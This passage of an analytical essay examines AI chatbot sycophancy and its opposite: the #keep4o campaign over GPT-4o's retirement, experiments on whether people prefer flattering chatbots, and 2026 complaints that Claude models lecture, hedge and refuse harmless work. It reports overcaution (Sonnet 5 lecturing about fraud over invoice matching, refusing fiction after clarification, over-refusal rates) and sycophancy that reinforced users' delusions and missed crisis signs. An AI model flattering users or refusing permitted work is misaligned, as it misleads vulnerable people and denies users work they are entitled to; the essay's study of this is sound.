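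The reported agreement between the two coders is also too high. Naito gives a kappa of 0.82, but the coders disagreed on 27 of 150 posts, so their raw agreement was 82 per cent, and kappa must be lower because it corrects for chance. The difference between the languages is large enough that it would probably remain under stricter coding, though it might be smaller.

### Routing, and the final removal

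Users who chose GPT-4o from the menu did not always get an answer from it. OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a conversation. The petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* included the demand "No hidden switches". Users who felt that GPT-4o's replies turned cold when they became upset may have been reading replies from a different model.

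On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI counted all users, most of the other 99.9 per cent did not have that option. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1 per cent of them would be 800,000 people, though fewer people use it on any given day. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that 47 per cent of paying users subscribed mainly for GPT-4o, but attributed the figure only to an unnamed report.

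OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it was withdrawing GPT-4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) pointed out that the company had given three months' notice for GPT-5, which left the menu on the same date. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". It also cited the promise of plenty of notice, and on this point the campaigners had a good case.

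They also revived a petition from April 2025, which had more than 13,000 signatures by 2 February and later passed 22,000, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to release the model openly and cited Anthropic's commitment to preserve its retired models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on the planned date, 641 days after launching it.

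Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own replacements before the deadline. OpenAI said that GPT-4o would remain available through the API, but on 17 February it removed the API model that matched the version in ChatGPT. Wu found in August 2026 that the most recent fixed version still on offer dated from November 2024, so anyone who rebuilt a companion on it was using an older GPT-4o than the one they had lost.

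Wu followed the hashtag through all of this, from August 2025 to March 2026. The collection contains 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, and posting reached its highest level around the February retirement. Wu had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, classify the posts according to a written codebook. It found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 posts, and each could count towards up to two categories:

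- Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship: 36.7 per cent
- The model's style and the quality of its answers: 30.6 per cent
- Users' rights and fair treatment: 29.3 per cent
- The lack of an equal replacement: 28.2 per cent
- Wider social or ethical values: 25.2 per cent
- Personal help with work, study or creative projects, and a shared history: 11.4 per cent

Of the posts that contained a demand, 46.3 per cent included a call for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, compared with 42.1 per cent for access to GPT-4o. Nobody has yet checked the coding of these demands. One person recoded the reasons given in 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement with the original coding.

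### Valued support or a symptom of flattery

The petitioners themselves say they want to keep GPT-4o because it helped them. *OpenAI should not discontinue ChatGPT model 4o* describes people who used its "steady presence" to manage stress, anxiety and isolation. In Lai's collection, 110 posts (7.4 per cent) present the model as a relief from loneliness. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison quotes, thought that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but also that suddenly withdrawing a model could hurt someone who had come to rely on it.

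Critics of the model answer that the attachment was itself a product of harmful flattery. OpenAI supplied some of the evidence. Days before the GPT-5 launch, it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Later that month it said GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o included less unhealthy emotional reliance. The version people missed in August also descended from the one OpenAI restored after the April rollback, which was still sycophantic. Yet when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it gave only usage and better successors as reasons, and did not mention flattery or dependency.

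By November 2025 OpenAI also faced several lawsuits over suicides, which Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in his newsletter together with the fate of GPT-4o. Lawsuits can make private conversations public, so they are valuable evidence of how a model behaved with a person in danger. But they contain allegations about the worst outcomes from people who had reason to sue, so they cannot show how often attachment to GPT-4o did harm. Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online since May 2023. The reporters found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to someone who seemed to believe them. This gives some sense of scale, but only among chats that people chose to share.

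In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on 14 emotional conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. A clinical psychologist wrote the ten user messages in each conversation. The researchers ran each conversation five times through each model, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
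|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy are small enough to be chance, but those in the other two rows are too large for that, and they run in opposite directions. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

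Keeman and Keeman's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that users misdiagnosed what they had lost. Every model had instructions to "be warm", which could have removed the difference in default manner that users complained about. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, so the scale had little room to separate them. GPT-5-mini, which they accessed through the API, was also smaller than the main GPT-5 model in ChatGPT. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians.

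The results on crises are more useful because the gap is wide. They suggest that a person could feel well supported by GPT-4o while it was missing signs of danger, so gratitude in a post is poor evidence that the support was safe.

### Ridicule of "lonely" users

Defenders of GPT-4o complained that opponents called them addicted, delusional or fake, and that this mockery made it easy to ignore their complaints about the product. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon, in a post he later deleted. He was talking about the model, but people who had publicly grieved for it could easily take the remark as contempt for them.

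The protesters had real complaints about quality. The fault on launch day had made answers worse. A Reddit user whom Willison quotes relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay, and said the change affected their ability to work. In January OpenAI named "creative ideation" among its reasons for having brought the model back. In Wu's data, 63 per cent of the posts that gave a reason did not mention trust or a relationship, so it was inaccurate to treat the campaign as just a gathering of lonely people.

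The data give less support to the idea that ridicule mainly hid complaints about quality, because people who objected to the mockery more often defended their attachment to GPT-4o than argued that GPT-5 did worse work. Wu counted 3,563 posts that objected to stigma. Of these, 38 per cent also appealed to trust or a relationship with the model, 19 per cent to its style and answers, and only 9 per cent to the lack of an equal replacement.

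These explanations can all be true at once. A person can get real comfort from a model that also flatters them, and then write a justified complaint about GPT-5's prose. The posts show that people had both practical and emotional objections, and that the emotional ones were common among people who used the hashtag. They can't show what share of all GPT-4o users felt that way.

The posts also don't show whether users were attached to the model's warmth or to its flattery. Lai's closest code, which covers feeling valued, validated and understood, appears in 9.6 per cent of posts, but agreement between the two readers was poor (a kappa of 0.35), and an honest answer can also make someone feel understood. OpenAI could have withdrawn the model from randomly chosen users a few weeks before the rest and asked both groups how they were, which would at least have tested whether the model helped people.

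### How OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone afterwards

OpenAI kept adjusting the personality of GPT-4o's successors. In the autumn of 2025 it promised a warmer default, and it later said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could also choose a base style such as "Friendly" and set levels of warmth and enthusiasm. These changes let OpenAI offer some of GPT-4o's personality without keeping the model, but the size of the campaign in February suggests that many supporters did not accept the newer models as a substitute.

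Warmer models also drew complaints. By March 2026 OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant, its version for everyday conversation, could seem "cringe" because it was overbearing or made unwarranted assumptions about a user's feelings (9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*). The company had also promised in January to reduce needless refusals and preachy answers. When it announced the next version on 3 March, it promised fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and said that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks (OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026).

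GPT-5.3 Instant also had an irritating habit of ending answers with clickbait-style teasers, such as "You'll never believe…", and OpenAI issued an update about two weeks later to reduce them. A senior editor at TechRadar, who had already published instructions for suppressing the teasers, wrote that he could see the difference (TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026)), though this was one person's impression after a day's use. Altman agreed with a user who said that ChatGPT's most distinguishing characteristic was its humanity. He said he felt this in the move from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, which he called his "favorite model to talk to".

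## Experiments on whether people detect and prefer a flattering chatbot

The posts about GPT-4o came from people who felt strongly enough to write them. Since October 2025, four teams have run experiments on how people react to flattering chatbots, and their results appear to conflict. One team found that people trusted a validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. A second found that people rated a fawning chatbot no higher than an ordinary one, and a third found that people slightly disliked extra flattery. In the smallest experiment, most people did not notice that one of their two chatbots kept agreeing with their mistakes.

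### What the flattering chatbot competed with

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Each participant read one reply that either affirmed the writer's conduct or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns.

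People preferred the validating replies on every measure. After the live chat, they rated the answers 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to use the chatbot again was 0.61 points higher. Their trust in its competence and in its integrity was also higher, each by a little under half a point. The gaps were somewhat larger for the imagined quarrels. People who received validating replies in the live chat were also about a point more convinced that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

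However, the experiment compared the flattering chatbot with a severe one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, printed the instructions for the live chat. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The team acknowledges the lack of a neutral version as a limitation, and adds that people often took neutral replies as approval. So the experiment shows that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that condemns them, but not that they prefer flattery to balanced advice.

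The validating version endorsed users' actions about as often as the commercial models people already use. When the team gave 11 of those models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had found at fault, their responses sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared three chatbot personas with an ordinary chatbot, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" persona was told to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona was told to look for merit in the user's view and criticise gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The ordinary chatbot, which served as the baseline, had no persona instructions.

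Naveed and Fain first ran standard tests on the four versions. In one, a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to a factual question. In another, each party to a conflict described it to the model in turn.

| Version | Correct answers after repeated pushback | Accepted the user's framing of a situation | Sided with both parties to the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
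| Baseline | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

On general-knowledge questions without pushback, all four scored 53 or 54 per cent. The instructions changed how readily the model gave way, but its knowledge stayed about the same.

Two hundred people then talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic persona did detectably better than the baseline.

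Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy–approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval in different conversations. A question such as whether plastics should be illegal has no correct answer, so nobody in the experiment preferred a wrong answer to a right one. People may instead have disliked being challenged. Their confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6 per cent of those with the baseline, although they changed their opinions about equally often with both.

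They may also have disliked its manner, because the instructions changed both its tone and how much it agreed. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a warm, personal style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made little difference to the ratings, which suggests that tone is not the whole explanation.

### More flattery than usual

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the effects of a chatbot that flatters more than those on the market. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to divide $1,000 between savings and a share fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. For each one, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, talked to a more sycophantic one, or went straight to the decision. Everyone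 experienced all three conditions several times.

The sycophantic version had one extra line in its system prompt, an instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". This raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62 per cent in the ordinary version to 77 per cent. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2.

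After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. They knew that the chatbots might differ in style but not how. The choice took effect for a randomly selected 1 per cent of participants, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

| | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
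|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The dislike of extra flattery is tiny, and the fall in the last row could be due to chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 percentage points, so the experiment is large enough to rule out any sizeable preference for more flattery. Switching to a newer model had an effect several times as large.

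This is consistent with Naveed and Fain's ratings. They had only about 50 people for each version, and their confidence intervals were roughly a quarter of a point either way, so they could not have detected a difference as small as 0.07. The three experiments together suggest that approval rises as a chatbot goes from stern to about as agreeable as today's products, then levels off or dips. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that companies have already tuned their models to roughly the level users like best. I'd treat the exact shape as unsettled, since only Naveed and Fain tested versions both less and more agreeable than usual.

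The result of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) fits this picture less well. In that study, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. If the neutral chatbot was less agreeable than an ordinary product, this is the same preference that Naveed and Fain found. If it was about as agreeable, the result contradicts Conlon and Schwardmann's, and the explanation must be what people were talking about.

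### Quarrels, practical problems and repeated use

The reasons the 500 participants gave suggest that the subject of the conversation matters. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Someone describing a quarrel may mainly want to be understood, and has no correct answer to check the advice against.

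Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for a chatbot more often when a task was complex or had a correct answer, and less often when it involved a moral choice. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved the accuracy of their decisions by 0.12 standard deviations. The sycophantic version stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, so its flattery replaced information that people wanted. This would explain why they found it slightly less useful.

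This remains a conjecture, because nobody has tested the same two chatbots on both quarrels and practical problems and compared the ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann included moral decisions, but a person's character is hardly at stake in choosing how much of $3 to give away. They acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects in conflicts between people or groups.

Naveed and Fain had another 198 people draft two emails, one of them a complaint about getting the wrong headphones, and revise them after feedback from one of the four versions of the chatbot. People who used the objective version lengthened their drafts by about 15 words, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic version. Automated grading showed no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails, possibly because the task was too easy for criticism to help.

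Participants gave all of these ratings in a single sitting. Cheng and colleagues' participants judged one reply or one conversation, and Conlon and Schwardmann's had six or seven conversations within about an hour. So the experiments can't test Kelsey Piper's guess that people enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people take subjective personal questions to chatbots, includes a three-week experiment. People with a sycophantic chatbot increasingly used it for such questions (a correlation of 0.62 between time and use). The rise was weaker with a balanced chatbot (0.40) and could have been chance, but a direct comparison of the two trends found no difference (p = 0.99). The experiment gives no sign that people got tired of the flattery, or that it won them over more than balanced answers did.

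In the same work, when asked only which answer they preferred at that moment, people favoured a model's original answers over those of a retrained version. When also asked to consider self-discovery, they chose the retrained version more often, though not clearly more than half the time. Thumbs-up buttons and most of the rating scales above measure preference in the moment.

### Whether people notice

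In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who used both a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic chatbot could tell them apart. The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each received two programs for training a model, with four planted errors in each, and had 10 to 15 minutes per program to improve it with a chatbot's help. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and a hidden step identified any mistaken belief in the student's message and passed it to the chatbot. One chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic, while the other had no such instruction and tended to correct the mistake.

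The students did far better with the corrective chatbot. On a scale where 0 is the faulty program and 100 is a version with every error fixed, their average improvement was 49 with the corrective chatbot and 5 with the sycophantic one. The scores varied widely between students, but a gap this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.003).

Their ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment showed no significant difference, though with 24 people a modest difference could have gone undetected. The students felt that the corrective chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more. But in interviews, only seven described a difference related to agreement, while five mentioned something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 had noticed no difference.

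Many of the students who noticed a difference blamed themselves. One thought their own uninformed questions had made the sycophantic chatbot less helpful. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. The logs don't support this explanation, since students put mistaken beliefs to both chatbots at about the same rate. But it was a reasonable guess, because the students had used each chatbot on a different problem and never saw two answers to the same question. The sycophantic chatbot also behaved much like the other when a question contained no mistake.

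Flattery is even harder to detect in personal advice. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, participants called the validating chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as they did the other version. Stanford University's (2026) account of the research suggests that this is partly because models seldom tell users outright that they are right. One test question came from someone who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. In one of the experiments, flattery shifted people's judgement more when they thought the adviser was objective.

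People can recognise flattery when someone asks them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, raters scored chatbots that the researchers had made more or less sycophantic, and the average scores differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a flattering chatbot would exceed one of a less flattering chatbot about 95 per cent of the time. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment were busy with a hard problem, and no one asked them to look for flattery while they worked.

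The scale also separately measures components of sycophancy that the other experiments combine. Raters who found a chatbot more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two studies), while those who found it more excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). These correlations nearly offset each other, so overall sycophancy had almost no relationship with trust. The "sycophantic" chatbots in different experiments may therefore gain trust if they are mainly enthusiastic or lose it if they are mainly obsequious.

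People may also discount flattery that they can't identify. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final decisions of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. The ordinary chatbot mostly argued for whatever the user favoured, yet it brought the two groups closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that it would drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users expect a certain slant and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments. The convergence almost disappeared with the more sycophantic version, which slanted its advice further than people were used to.

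Experience with AI seems to help. Convergence was greater among people who used AI at least weekly. In Bo and colleagues' study, sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots more, although these students were no better at noticing it.

### The trend across models

Cheng and colleagues warn that training on users' approval could make models more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for such a trend by plotting sycophancy scores against release dates for 102 models from 17 companies, some as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1.

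To calculate the score, the researchers sent every model the same 60 opening messages, two for each of the thirty decisions, with the user leaning a different way in each. They kept only the first reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, compared each reply with a list of arguments for either side and counted those that supported or opposed the user's leaning. A reply with three supporting arguments and one opposing argument scores 75 per cent. A model's score is its average over the 60 replies, and 50 per cent means balance.

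Every model scored above 50. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. The first few models scored somewhat lower than later ones, but since 2024 the trend has been flat, at −0.24 percentage points a year (p = 0.77). Separate ratings of agreement and flattery did not rise substantially either.

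Claude's counting of the arguments looks reasonably sound. Four research assistants repeated it on 160 conversations from the experiment. Claude agreed with them on 79 per cent of the arguments, while they agreed with one another on 73 per cent. However, 27 per cent of replies contained no argument for either side. Conlon and Schwardmann scored these as 50, which pulls all the models' scores towards the middle and makes the models look more alike than they are. They also had to switch to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count arguments for models added after April 2026, which could hide or create a small shift among the newest ones.

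The chart also covers only first replies about economic decisions. A model that starts out balanced but switches to the user's view when the user objects would score well, although Naveed and Fain's baseline lost many correct answers this way. Each model gets a single point, so the chart could easily miss a short-lived update such as the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Sycophancy can rise and fall across one company's models even when the overall average stays flat. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The increase in 2.5 was statistically significant but small in practical terms, and most of it disappeared in 3.0.

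*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared systems from the time of ChatGPT-3.5 with 2024 models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The later models agreed with users' stated positions much less often and gave more neutral answers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's chart, by contrast, the earliest models are less sycophantic. Both findings can be right because the tests measure different behaviour. A model can decline to take a side on abortion and still offer mostly supporting reasons to someone who is leaning towards buying shares.

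## Complaints about newer models in 2026 and how to check them

Many of the complaints about Claude in 2026 were nearly the opposite of those about GPT-4o. Users said Claude argued with them, suspected their motives and wrote answers they could hardly follow. Some users said ChatGPT still flattered them.

### What users said

In April the complaints were mostly about competence. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that Claude had "regressed to the point it cannot be trusted" with complex engineering, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

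Tone became the issue at the end of May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and described it as more likely to flag uncertainty about its own work. Gizmodo's *Claude Got an ‘Honesty’ Upgrade* includes the reaction "I miss when it was just wrong sometimes and didn't tell me about it". In June the programmer Bram Cohen complained in *Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?* that Claude "frames everything as an argument between you and it". Cohen thinks the trouble started with Opus 4.7 and became insufferable with Claude Fable 5.

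Complaints about Claude Sonnet 5 began within days of its release on 30 June. IT之家's *Claude Sonnet 5上线后遭大量投诉* (2026), a round-up from a Chinese technology site, includes a complaint from a Reddit user who asked the model to match invoices with purchase orders and got a lecture about fraud. In *I used to love Claude* (2026), Andrew Grush describes asking for help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Sonnet 5 refused, and kept refusing after Grush explained that this was fiction.

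By late August people were complaining about the newer models' prose. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected Reddit posts from users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT who found the answers long, showy and hard to read. Some had gone back to older models. People had nicknamed Claude's style "Claudish". A commenter on Cohen's essay called the newer models "jargony" because they described their work in made-up terms.

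Others preferred the newer models. One programmer, who used Claude for computational geometry, wrote after Fable 5's release that Opus reported "like a student" and Fable "like a colleague". TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from 12 September, described Reddit users as divided over whether AI had become less sycophantic, with some finding recent versions of ChatGPT less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o.

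Critics of Claude disagreed about which models were worse. Grush had the fewest problems with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but Cohen said the decline began with 4.7. Grush listed Sonnet 4.6 among the models that pushed back most, while Cohen thought it was the best one to talk to about anything human.

### What Anthropic intended and what it measured

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people and warns against needless caveats, unrequested moral lectures, assuming bad intent on thin evidence and refusing to engage with fiction. If Grush and the Reddit user with the invoices described their conversations accurately, Claude fell short of that standard.

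In the preface, Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals and promises to be open about the gaps, for example in its system cards, the reports on tests and risks that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 includes a test of over-refusal, which means refusing requests that touch on a sensitive subject but are fine to answer. The company sent each model harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, both through the API without a system prompt and with the instructions used on claude.ai, its consumer site.

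| Share of harmless requests refused | API, no system prompt | With claude.ai's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.99% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |

Sonnet 5 refused more than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, mostly on questions about explosives. But adding claude.ai's instructions raised Sonnet 5's refusal rate by 0.95 percentage points, five times the gap between the two models on the API. Even rates this low can produce many complaints. If each request carries an independent 1.54 per cent chance of refusal, someone who sends 50 sensitive but harmless requests has a 54 per cent chance of at least one refusal, compared with 39 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

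The system card contains more evidence for the complaints about tone. People who tried Sonnet 5 inside Anthropic before its release reported that it was preachy, hedged too much and was cooler than Sonnet 4.6 in personal conversations. Anthropic also ran about 2,900 automated investigations of each model, in which one AI probed the model and another graded its behaviour. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but scored slightly higher on "wet blanket", Anthropic's measure of an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. The company thinks the two changes may be linked. Cohen had made a similar guess about earlier models, blaming a clumsy attempt to make Claude less sycophantic.

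These investigations found that over-refusal was about the same as with Sonnet 4.6, so the rise in refusals is less certain than the change in tone. Anthropic's measurements also don't fit well with the idea that Claude as a whole had swung from flattery to hostility. In the classifier figures that Willison quoted in May, Claude was most often sycophantic in guidance conversations about spirituality. Two months later, Grush got a flat refusal on a closely related subject.

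The system cards contain little evidence about wordiness. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 gave longer answers than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. It had also found Sonnet 5's reasoning text harder to follow than that of other recent models, but a model produces this text before its answer, so the finding is little evidence about the prose that users complained about.

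### Four explanations for a perceived decline

There are at least four ways to explain a wave of such complaints, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should also be true |
|---|---|
| The model changed | The old and new models answer the same prompts differently in the same tool with the same settings. Going back to the old model cures the problem. |
| A filter, system prompt, default setting or usage limit changed | Older models in the same app get worse on the same day. The problem shrinks or disappears when the same model runs without the app's additions. |
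| The style grates more as it becomes common | Saved answers from months ago now annoy the same person just as much. People new to the chatbot notice no decline. |
| Dissatisfied users post more | Complaints multiply, but a random sample of users is no unhappier than before. |

The best-supported explanation for Sonnet 5's cooler tone is that the model changed. Pilot users noticed the tone before any public argument about it had begun, and the automated grading also supports this explanation. But pilot users are not a random sample, and Anthropic says some of their feedback did not match its measurements.

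Changes in how a model is run, rather than in the model itself, explain several other complaints. After the April outcry, Anthropic confirmed that it had adjusted the default level of reasoning in its programming tool, Claude Code. Fortune (2026) linked the complaints to this change and described it as a way to save tokens. Anthropic denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. Either way, users were right that something had changed. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's earlier admission that a bug had degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers for a month.

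People can mistake the effects of a filter for a model's personality. In September, Hacker News users discussed Claude's refusal to work with a book of poetry that had entered the US public domain on 1 January. One commenter attributed the refusal to a copyright filter that nobody had updated, according to The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026). If that is right, the refusal did not reflect Claude's character.

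Fable 5 came with filters that passed many biology and security questions to Opus 4.8. Cohen was "downgraded" this way after asking about policies for disclosing security flaws. Anthropic also limited Fable's help with building rival AI models, and the title of Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, sums up the objection. The over-refusal test ran without the live product's safeguards, so Fable's low rate in the table probably doesn't reflect these effects.

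Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards in June, after a US export-control order forced it to take Fable 5 offline for a time. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, was among those that pushed back, which fits this suspicion and which retraining Sonnet 5 can't explain. But the reported pushback would also fit if Grush had become more alert to being contradicted.

There is less evidence on whether familiar habits annoy people more over time. Many complaints do concern stock phrases, which can become harder to ignore with repetition. Cohen was tired of offers to "gently push back". Neowin's testers told Sonnet 5 not to end with a question, and it then began nearly every answer with a reminder to itself not to ask one. As a rough check, Cohen showed Fable's answer to Opus 4.6, which agreed that it was obnoxious. But Opus had just answered the same question and may have preferred its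 own style. People who don't know which model wrote which answer would be better judges.

Forum complaints do not show how common an impression is. The AI Downside, for instance, exists to document the drawbacks of AI. In a 168-vote poll in Grush's article, 36 per cent found Claude far too preachy, 14 per cent had met the problem once or twice, and 39 per cent had not met it at all. The voters had chosen to open an article about the latest models ruining Claude, so the share of all users who find it too preachy could be much lower. *5 Reasons Why Users Ditch Claude* (Adorno, 2026) lists other grievances alongside lecturing, including tight usage limits and Anthropic's plan to put invisible watermarks in Claude's text.

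### A careful audit of ChatGPT

Separating a model from the product around it requires testing both. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit released in April, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through API versions that OpenAI provides to match it.

The team took 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench. The messages included conspiracy theories, signs of mania and a question about whether being shut down feels like anything. Another AI model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. For the website, research assistants copied each message into the chat by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next. With two models and two routes, this made 56 conversations.

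Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours and four helpful ones. They scored each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong), and one reply could contain several instances. The figures below are average scores per reply.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
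| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

On the website, GPT-5 scored less than a third as high as GPT-4o for harmful behaviours and about half as high for sycophancy, so users who found it less flattering were right. Kirgis and colleagues describe GPT-5's remaining sycophancy as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply, but strong instances count three times towards its score of 0.78, so the number of instances must have been lower.

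Someone who tested GPT-4o only through the API would have concluded that it almost never suggested outside help, but its score for doing so was 40 times higher on the website. For GPT-5, the difference in harmful behaviours between the API and the website is well within the margin of error.

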